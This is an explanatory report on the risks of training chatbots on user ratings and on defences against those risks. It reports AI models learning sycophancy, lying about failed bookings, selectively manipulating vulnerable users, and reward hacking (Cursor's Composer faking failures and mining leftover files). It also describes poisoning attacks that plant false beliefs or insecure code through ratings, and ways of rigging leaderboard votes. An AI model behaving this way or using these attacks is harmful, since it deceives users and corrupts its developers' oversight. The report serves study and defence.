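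The users who complained most loudly were reacting to absurd praise. When one of them asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Two days of public use revealed a fault that had looked like an improvement in the A/B tests. The test users and the people who complained may not have disagreed, because a user may enjoy a single flattering answer and recognise the pattern only after seeing dozens of screenshots of the same flattery.

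The rollback didn't end the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Those updates included GG, the version OpenAI had just restored. OpenAI kept GG for its gains in maths, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't explain most of what happened over that spring and summer. The cases also don't show how much any version contributed.

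### How much of the flattery came from ratings

OpenAI's engineers concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The company hasn't published the weights or the results of retraining the model without the thumbs data. Meta's experiment is stronger evidence of cause and effect, because its three versions differed only in the weight given to hearts.

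The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had extracted it before and after the rollback. He said the earlier prompt told ChatGPT to "try to match the user's vibe", and the later one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The earlier prompt could have made a tendency from training more visible, but it can't explain why users in the A/B tests liked the result.

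It is also unclear how strongly people prefer flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets of human choices between answers. A language model graded how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Its grades matched human experts' judgements about 92% of the time.

| Collection | Who chose | Chosen answer more agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
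|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

In the remaining comparisons, both answers were equally agreeable. Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right and it was reasonable to prefer agreement. But when users made invalid moral claims, the gap rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while it was slightly negative in Community Alignment.

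The preference depends on who is choosing, what they are discussing and what they are asked to do, so "users like flattery" is too simple an explanation. Of the three, Chatbot Arena is the most similar to a thumbs button in a live product, and its users' preference was strongest in a category where agreement can cause real harm.

### An earlier warning from simulated users

Six months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had tested how far such training could go. It would have been unethical to let a manipulative chatbot loose on real people, so they used language models to play the users. Each round of training had four steps:

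1. The chatbot, usually the small model Llama 3 8B, replied to a large number of simulated users.
2. Another model took the user's point of view and rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. The researchers discarded the rest.
4. A method called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) made replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it doesn't need people to compare two answers to the same prompt.

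The updated chatbot then met more users, and the cycle continued until the ratings stopped rising. The researchers did this in four settings.

| Setting | The user's situation | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to continue a harmful habit, such as gambling | Approval | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool fails | Hearing nothing about the failure | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
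| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Trying it and having a good experience | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks about a contested issue | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the chatbot had already been through safety training. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medicines from work to sell. The trained chatbot called this a temporary loan and advised her how to avoid being noticed. Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest more than three times the size of the Llama model, developed similar problems.

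### How training singled out vulnerable users

In the first experiments, every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Most preferred sound advice, but a minority were "gameable", meaning that the chatbot could win their approval with harmful replies. The chatbot could see a short description of each user, and the descriptions of gameable users suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot.

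Even when only 2% of users could be manipulated into giving good ratings, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the other 98% proper advice. It also did this when the user descriptions didn't mention gullibility but differed between the two groups in other details.

Some invented ratings show why training leads there.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Rating from gameable users (2%) | Rating from others (98%) | Average |
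|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 6 | 8 | 7.96 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encouragement for gameable users only | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

Targeting gives the best average by only 0.06 points, so a company that looked at the average would see no reason to investigate.

The selection step can also give a small group a large influence. If all the gameable users gave a 9 and nobody else did, their conversations would all fall in the top sixteenth and make up about a third of the positive examples, or 16 times their share of users.

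GPT-4o, by contrast, flattered nearly everyone, including people who found the flattery ridiculous and complained within two days. A chatbot that flattered only the people who welcomed it might have drawn very few complaints.

Newer research suggests that chatbots already adapt in this direction. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching description of the user directly before the question, 14 models became more likely to agree wrongly, by an average of seven percentage points. This shows that details about a user can change how readily a model agrees, and targeted training would build on that ability. The experiment did not train the models on ratings.

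### Why safety training and judges helped only in part

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by adding examples from two public safety datasets to the training data. This had little effect in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. One likely reason is that the examples included no users like the gameable ones, so the chatbot could respond properly to the examples without changing how it treated gameable users.

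They also had GPT-4o-mini, a small model, read the conversations and discard harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and they tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. These approaches often reduced the harm, but none was best in every setting.

In the booking setting, the judge stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about successful bookings. The chatbot instead learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to recognise as dishonest, because a helpful travel agent might ask the same question. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained.

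Standard public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't reveal the problem, because training on user ratings left the scores unchanged. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety data improved the scores but didn't stop the harm in therapy conversations, so a company relying on these benchmarks could have wrongly concluded that the added data had fixed the problem.

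These experiments show what can happen but don't measure how often it does. The booking tool always failed, and simulated users who took the chatbot's harmful advice had unrealistically good experiences. Real people may also be less predictable than a language model playing a role. The judge was weak by current standards, and a better one might have detected the odd question about the weather. But the targeting result depends on only a few users rewarding harmful replies, and Claude users gave thumbs up to distorting conversations, which suggests that such users exist.

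### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor applies the same basic idea to programming, where a failure is usually easier to see. In each cycle, Jackson and colleagues collect billions of tokens (pieces of text) from customers' sessions with its model Composer, turn customers' responses into rewards, adjust the model's weights and run tests. They release the new version if the tests show no serious decline. Because the cycle is short, the data come from almost the same version that the engineers are training. Older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

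In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, customers kept its edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and waiting times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no baselines or margins of error. The gains are plausible but small, and well below Meta's 28%.

Composer also learned the two tricks described earlier, issuing invalid commands on purpose and asking needless questions. Cursor responds that real customers expose such cheating, so each attempt becomes a bug report.

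Cursor's later experience gives the argument some support. Cursor used 25 times as many artificial tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2, and the model found unexpected ways to cheat on them. In one type of task, engineers removed a feature from a program and asked the model to rebuild it, with automated tests as the reward. Sometimes the model recovered the missing information from leftover files instead of working it out. A company therefore can't avoid reward hacking just by not training on user feedback.

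But the argument works only if customers notice the failure and their reaction affects the reward. With the invalid commands, customers could see that a task had failed, but Cursor was discarding those cases, so their displeasure did not affect the reward.

Harms that users don't notice are a more serious difficulty. Suppose Composer can write a login page in two ways. Both work when the programmer tries them, but one lets an attacker read other people's passwords. The programmer would keep either version, so both earn the same reward for being kept. If the unsafe version is quicker to write and leads to fewer impatient messages, training will favour it. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour, while an attack might come a year later and mainly hurt the programmer's customers, who have never used Cursor.

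Frequent updates can hide such a trend. Suppose each update makes unsafe code 1% more common than in the previous version. No ordinary test would detect a change that small, but after 100 updates, unsafe code would be 2.7 times as common. At one update every five hours, 100 updates would take three weeks. Cursor could catch the trend by also comparing each new version with a fixed one from a month earlier, using security tests that aren't part of the reward.

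### Limiting the influence of ratings

The simplest remedy is to give ratings less weight. Han and colleagues recommend trying several weights and stopping before the side effects become too large. In their tests, a lower weight reduced some side effects more than others. The moderate version had about a third of the aggressive version's gain in hearts and slightly less than a third of its loss in helpfulness, but about 60% of its increase in goodbyes and all of its increase in safety violations.

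Giving thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings a low weight also offers little protection when two answers score the same on every other reward, because even a tiny weight then decides between them. The preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested neither favoured nor penalised disempowering answers overall. Adding ratings that leaned towards such answers could therefore make the combined reward favour them at almost any weight.

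Nie and colleagues limit how far training can go. After version 12 failed, they treated a win rate above 65% as a warning and aimed for about 60%. In the Bradley–Terry formula, 60% corresponds to a lead of 0.41 points, 65% to 0.62 and version 12's 70.7% to 0.88. The next three versions increased engagement again. But the evidence for this limit is mainly one failure, and the limit protects the accuracy of the reward model. If the reward model accurately predicts that users will welcome a harmful answer, staying below 65% only slows the model's move towards that answer.

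### Setting minimum standards

A company can also require an answer to reach a minimum level of helpfulness and safety before user ratings count. Han and colleagues suggest this for the goodbye problem, though they did not test it. In the invented GPT-4o example, a minimum of 0.8 on the main reward would rule out the flattering answer, which scored 0.7, however much users liked it. A weighted average can't guarantee this, because enough popularity can make up for low quality.

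The weakness of a minimum standard is that training will favour the most pleasing answer that just passes. In the booking experiment, for example, the chatbot stopped telling lies that the judge rejected and learned a subtler tactic that the judge accepted. The standard is only as good as the model that checks it, so engineers need to read answers that scored just above the threshold and update the check when they find new tactics.

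Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose changing the data before training. A company could recruit a more representative group of people to judge answers, then check separately how they rate answers that agree with valid claims and answers that agree with invalid ones. If raters favor agreement with invalid moral claims, the company could give those examples less weight. This would keep the benefit of ratings when users are right to want agreement, but someone would have to decide which moral claims are invalid.

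### Measuring what happens later

OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. By August 2025, it had changed how it used feedback and was working on ways to measure usefulness over time.

Whether that helps depends on what the company measures. Daily return is a longer-term measure than a thumbs up, and it favoured HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so the study doesn't prove that heavy use caused these outcomes. But it does mean a company can't treat frequent use as a sign that people are doing well.

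Better measures would be based on results. A chatbot provider could contact a random sample of users a month later and ask whether they followed the advice and whether they regretted it. A coding company could check whether an edit later caused a fault. These measures are slow. Composer could go through 144 versions in the 30 days needed to learn how one of them turned out. They also miss people who still hold a false belief and are grateful for it.

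A model trained directly on long-term outcomes could learn to influence people over weeks instead of minutes. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, but the training was too unstable to increase the harm. They expect manipulation to become more effective as such methods improve. Using long-term measures to decide whether to keep a model would be safer than making them part of its reward.

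### Using ratings only for evaluation

A company could go further and keep ratings out of training, using them only to compare finished models. Meta's reward model would suit this because it predicted changes in hearts well. Han and colleagues recommend using it alongside separate checks of accuracy, helpfulness and safety to block bad releases.

Nie and colleagues stopped using user reactions as a direct reward and instead used them to help rank candidate answers. The top-ranked answers then became training examples. This weakens the influence of ratings, but the model still learns from what users liked.

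User feedback has some influence on a model even when a company uses it only for evaluation. OpenAI chose HH from a handful of candidates partly because users preferred it, and such a choice can favour flattery even if no candidate was trained on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. One choice among eight versions has far less influence than a million training examples, but the effect accumulates if a company makes such a choice every month. To guard against this, the company needs some tests that can stop a launch regardless of how popular the new version is.

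After the rollback, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the A/B results look good. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports that in early measurements, sycophantic answers were less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

Some users disliked the change and said GPT-5 felt colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

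## Malicious feedback aimed at changing a model

Honest ratings given without malice can make a model worse, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update. Other people give feedback because they want to change a model. Trolls want to provoke a chatbot or break it, usually with no particular result in mind. Feedback poisoners give dishonest ratings to change the model in a specific way, such as making it write insecure code. Campaigners openly and sincerely ask a company to change a model or keep it. A single thumbs up could come from any of these people, so a company has to look for patterns across many ratings.

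### Tay and BlenderBot

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to learn from the people who talked to it. Users soon had it posting racist and abusive messages. Microsoft suspended Tay within 16 hours, by which time it had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to the AI Incident Database. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". They influenced Tay through messages rather than ratings, but the case showed how quickly a hostile group could spoil a system that learned from the public.

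Meta faced the same risk in 2022 with BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot that it planned to improve using conversations and feedback. In one set of these conversations, paid reviewers judged 31% of users' messages to be poor, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested ways to learn from both well-meaning and malicious users. The researchers simulated users who labelled messages as safe or unsafe, and trained a classifier on the labels. Half the users were "helpers", who labelled everything correctly. The other half were trolls, who mostly gave the wrong label 80% of the time, so about 40% of all labels were wrong.

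The filters they tested work roughly like this:

1. Train a model on part of the data and have it predict the labels for the rest.
2. Mark each label that disagrees with the prediction as suspicious.
3. Discard the suspicious labels, or discard everything from users who have too many of them, or do both.
4. Train the final classifier on what remains.

| Method | Error rate, helpers only | Error rate, half ordinary trolls | Error rate, half "gaslight" trolls |
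|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Discard suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Discard suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Discard both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Discard exactly the trolls' data | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Filtering worked best against ordinary trolls when it considered each user's whole record as well as single labels. But the filters also removed good data. Only 54% of what the best one discarded came from the trolls' bad examples, and every filter in the table slightly increased the error rate when there were no trolls. Even perfect filtering left an error rate of 8% instead of 4%, because the model had less data to learn from.

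The "gaslight" trolls submitted only subtly harmful messages and labelled them all safe. These three filters made the results worse, and no method that Ju and colleagues tried did better than ordinary training. One likely reason is that the model doing the checking had no correctly labelled messages of that kind to learn from. The experiment used only about 200 labelled messages at a time, so the exact error rates wouldn't apply to a large product. Meta nevertheless said in its report on the chatbot, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), that it planned to filter future training data by user.

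### Poisoning by an ordinary user

A troll who mislabels everything is fairly easy to spot, but a more careful attacker would behave normally except on one subject. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by MIT researchers, tested whether someone with an ordinary account could use ratings to plant a false claim in a model.

The attacker in this study can choose what to ask and how to rate the answer, but can't write the answer or edit the training data. The attacker therefore has to get the model to produce the false or unsafe answer some of the time, and then rate that answer highly. If the company later trains on those ratings, the model may give the same answer to other users who ask ordinary questions.

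Hillel and colleagues simulated this with Zephyr, a model with about 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and checked their results with a Qwen model of similar size. In the main experiments, they trained on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. They used KTO, the method Williams and colleagues had used with simulated users.

| Attacker's goal | Poisoned choice before, multiple choice | Poisoned choice after, multiple choice | Open-ended answers after |
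|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | 5% | 51–65% | Little effect |
| Belief in false financial news | 34% | 81% | Little effect |
| Insecure code | – | 53% | 60% |

In the multiple-choice test, the model only had to pick between a true statement and a false one. When it had to answer in its own words, it reverted to what it had known before, even after training on 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it repeated the false claim in 16% of its answers. Insecure code was much easier to plant. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the model already knew both the safe and the unsafe way to write the code, and training only had to change which one it preferred.

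A company that checked only general test scores would have missed the attack with the invented animal. After the attack, the model's score on TinyMMLU, a short test of knowledge in many subjects, fell only from 63% to around 60%.

The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned examples about financial news among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false claim 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback is about other things and does little to counteract them.

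The attack works with more than one training method, but it may be far weaker with some of them. Hillel and colleagues repeated the experiment with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They describe the effects as comparable, but report only 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open-ended answers.

### Whether it would work on a commercial chatbot

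Hillel and colleagues put all the poisoned examples directly into the training data. A real attacker would first have to get them past a selection process that companies don't disclose. If a company has 10 million positively rated answers and picks 100,000 at random, each answer has a 1% chance of selection, and the attacker would need to submit positive ratings for about 10,000 answers to get 100 into the training data.

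Meta trained its model for predicting users' heart reactions on a million answers, so 100 poisoned examples would make up 0.01% of the data, about a hundredth of the lowest share in the experiment on false news. The number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share, but nobody has shown this at such a low share.

Commercial training can also weaken a rating's effect on the model, for example by combining ratings with other rewards or, as Nie and colleagues did, by using predicted reactions only to help rank candidate answers. Some training uses no ratings and instead rewards the model when a program confirms that a mathematical answer is right or that code passes its tests. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that an attacker then has no ratings to corrupt, provided the company runs the training on computers it trusts. Such checks can't judge whether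 a reply was tactful, so companies still have a reason to ask people.

Another experiment also suggests that poisoning is harder than the multiple-choice results imply. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) trained a Pythia model and a Qwen model on preference data with 10% of the pairs poisoned, so that they would speak against AI when certain subjects came up. The attack worked in 30% of cases with the Pythia model and 7% with the Qwen model. The models had learned to prefer the poisoned answers in the training data, but this only partly affected their answers to new questions.

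A newer model isn't necessarily safer. Hillel and colleagues found that GPT-5 could be led to produce the false statements in 43% of attempts, though they couldn't train it on the resulting ratings. Companies may also deliberately over-represent rated answers. In Meta's data, answers with hearts were about 100 times as common as in real use. An attacker only has to outvote the honest users who rate answers on the same subject, and for an obscure software library there may be almost none.

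Judging by the experiments, one person's ratings alone are unlikely to broadly change what a large chatbot believes. A small change in a narrow subject is more plausible, particularly in code, where the attack also had its strongest effect on open-ended answers. Such a change would also be difficult for outsiders to notice.

### Rigging votes on leaderboards

Attackers can try to change a model's reputation, rather than the model itself, by rigging votes on a public leaderboard. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a visitor asks a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site ranks models from these votes using the Bradley–Terry formula. The ranking affects which models people choose and which companies get funding. Rigged votes can also reach training data, because LMArena has published more than 100,000 votes for others to use.

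Anonymity is supposed to prevent cheating, but *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that simple software could recognise a chosen model from its wording with more than 95% accuracy. An attacker could then vote whenever that model appeared and skip the other comparisons. The researchers simulated this attack using about 1.7 million real votes and did not run it on the live site.

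| Change in rank | Rigged votes | Questions the attacker had to ask |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker has to ask so many questions because the chosen model appears in only about one comparison in 65. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found a way to use the other comparisons too. If model A is just behind model B, a vote for a third model over B lowers B's score and helps A overtake it. They report that a few hundred such votes can improve a model's rank. With 20,000 rigged votes, their method raised models by about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who voted only on comparisons that included the chosen model.

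In later simulations, *InterPol* (Cho and Kim, 2026) reduced the number of questions the attack needed by about 19% by using better software for recognising models. When the attacker also voted against competitors, the reduction was about 70%.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can raise a model's rank with honest votes. If a model is unusually good at Hungarian, its supporters can ask all their questions in Hungarian and vote for whichever answer is better. This moved one model from 33rd to 18th place in a dataset of about 100,000 votes. A developer can also submit copies of another model that usually beats a rival's model but loses to the developer's own. Combining the two methods raised one model by 45 places, although most models moved far less.

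A leaderboard with more votes is harder to rig, but only in proportion to the number of votes. In the dataset that Fleisig and colleagues used, fewer than 2,000 rigged votes could often move a model up two or three places. The same share of LMArena's main text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes, would be about 100,000. The number needed also depends on how close the competing models' scores are, because a model just below a cluster of almost equal scores can pass several models with a small improvement.

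### What the leaderboard did about it

The first study's team told Chatbot Arena's developers about the problem in August 2024 and worked with them on defences. The site already used bot detection, limits on how often people could vote, and checks for suspicious users. The developers then began adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots. At the time of the study, they knew of no real attempt to rig the ranking.

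Without any defences, the attack would cost about $440, mainly to build the software that recognises the model. If the site ignored repeated questions, each new one would cost the attacker about $2.20 to prepare. Moving from fifth place to first would then cost about $6,900 if the attacker needed a new question only for each vote, or $453,000 if every attempt needed one.

These defences also affect honest users, who may ask different questions once they have to log in. A limit set at the median number of questions per person, which the study gives as an example, would restrict the more active half of honest users.

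Checks for suspicious voting are easier to evade. Attackers can use the public ranking to vote like everyone else whenever their chosen model doesn't appear. The site could publish slightly inaccurate scores and look for accounts whose votes match them, but this would give honest readers a less accurate ranking. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that contradicted the models' past results. Even with a strict version of this filter, their attacks still raised the chosen model six or seven places. The filter would also discard honest votes for an underrated model.

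None of these checks would catch honest votes on carefully chosen questions. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping questions by subject or language and giving each group equal weight. The site would have to choose the groups, and that choice would affect the ranking.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 after about two weeks' notice, and the protests grew again.

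*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One person who used it as a creative partner called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". Lai concludes that the loss of choice helped turn private complaints into a collective protest, although the study can show only a correlation between the two.

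*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. A language model sorted them by the reasons they gave for keeping GPT-4o. Among posts with a clear reason, 37% mentioned trust or an emotional bond, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement, while 29% argued that the decision to retire the model violated users' rights or was illegitimate.

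The campaign was open about what it wanted, so it was not feedback poisoning. A public post that says "I want GPT-4o back" is true even if 10,000 people coordinate it. The campaign would have become brigading if its members had agreed to give every GPT-5 answer a thumbs down, including the good ones, because those ratings would have given OpenAI false information about the answers.

But honest feedback can still be unrepresentative, as the votes on Hungarian questions show. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's from 6,270, which posted about ten times each. Both searched for #keep4o, a hashtag that people who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to use. The posts are good evidence that some people lost something they valued, but to learn how many users felt that way, OpenAI would have needed to ask a random sample of GPT-4o users.

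The attachment may also have been part of the problem. OpenAI had listed less emotional reliance on the chatbot as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, so some campaigners may have wanted back what OpenAI was trying to reduce. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. On this view, the protest is a symptom of harm as well as a complaint.

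This argument has some force, but a company could use it to dismiss anyone who likes a product the company wants to withdraw. It also doesn't address the complaints of people whose work depended on GPT-4o, or of those who objected to losing it without notice. OpenAI could address those complaints with a longer transition, even if it was right to retire the model. It could also test specific claims about the models directly. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* tested the claim that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy and found that they had not.

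### Limits per account and duplicate removal

A company that trains on ratings can limit how many it uses from each account. Suppose 45 honest users each give a thumbs down to a certain kind of answer, while an attacker with five accounts gives it 250 thumbs up. About 85% of the ratings are positive. If the company counts only one rating per account, the figure falls to 10%.

A limit makes attacks more expensive but doesn't prevent them. In the earlier example, the attacker needed 10,000 ratings to get 100 into the training data. With a limit of ten per account, that would take 1,000 accounts. Meta found hundreds of thousands of mass-produced accounts in a single case, so a determined attacker might be able to buy 1,000. The limit also discards useful ratings from people who use a chatbot all day, who may be among the best at noticing its mistakes.

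The company can also keep only one conversation from each group of nearly identical ones. Poisoned examples tend to resemble each other because they all promote the same claim. Attackers can vary their wording to get past this filter, and making it stricter discards more conversations that only happen to be similar.

The filter's main drawback is that real faults also produce similar feedback. If 500 people give a thumbs down to the same wrong dose of a medicine, the filter would reduce their reports to one. The company can avoid this by removing duplicates only from the training data and keeping the full count for detecting incidents.

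### Screening conversations and combining ratings

Software can check whether the answer in each rated conversation is true and safe, and whether the user seems to have steered the model towards it. But attacks are rare. If 200 of a million conversations are poisoned, and the software catches 90% of them while wrongly rejecting 1% of the honest ones, it will discard 180 poisoned conversations and about 10,000 honest ones. Fewer than 2% of the conversations it rejects will be attacks, so the company can't treat a rejection as grounds for banning someone.

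If screening removed 1% of the honest data, the losses would probably include a lot of feedback from novelists who ask for invented facts and security researchers who ask for insecure code, so the model would learn less from them. A random loss of the same size would hardly matter. Screening also means that software examines private conversations more closely because users gave feedback on them.

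Robust aggregation combines ratings so that a small or coordinated group has little influence. A company can give more weight to people with a good record, as platforms can with reports. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, proposes having several users rate each chatbot message and using latent class analysis, a statistical method, to infer the correct labels from the pattern of agreement. In his experiments, this worked even when most raters were trolls, as long as they were consistent. Consistently wrong answers still separate safe messages from unsafe ones, although the company needs other information to tell which group is the safe one.

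This method takes few resources to run, but it needs several ratings of the same answer, and a private answer normally has only one reader. To get more ratings, the company would have to show the answer to other people, which raises privacy problems, or generate answers to questions it wrote itself.

Robust methods also have side effects. Fleisig and colleagues tested a ranking method that gives less weight to wins by weak models. The largest gain from submitting copies fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. Such methods may also ignore a minority that is right, as can happen with user reports.

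### Comparing the model before and after

A company can also train a trial version on each new batch of feedback and compare it with the previous version before release. The company needs to ask both versions the same specific questions and examine the answers that changed, because the MIT study showed that general tests aren't enough.

It can't test every possible claim, but it can use the batch as a guide:

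1. Software sorts the rated conversations by subject.
2. It writes several ordinary questions about each subject, without copying anything from the rated conversations.
3. Both versions answer them, and the software looks for changes in facts, recommendations or the safety of code.
4. A person reads the largest changes and decides whether the new answers are better.

If the new version has started to recommend insecure code, the company can discard the batch or look for the cause. To find the cause, it can train on half the batch, see whether the fault appears, and repeat the process with whichever half produces it. With 1,000 groups of conversations, this takes about ten rounds if a single group is responsible. It takes longer if the poisoned examples are spread over many groups, because each half may contain too few of them to produce the fault.

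The comparison works even if the company can't tell which ratings were dishonest, and it can also catch harmful changes caused by honest ratings. It requires extra computing and delays each update. A company that retrains a model every few months can easily fit in a few days of tests, but Cursor's five-hour cycle leaves very little time for anyone to read the answers.
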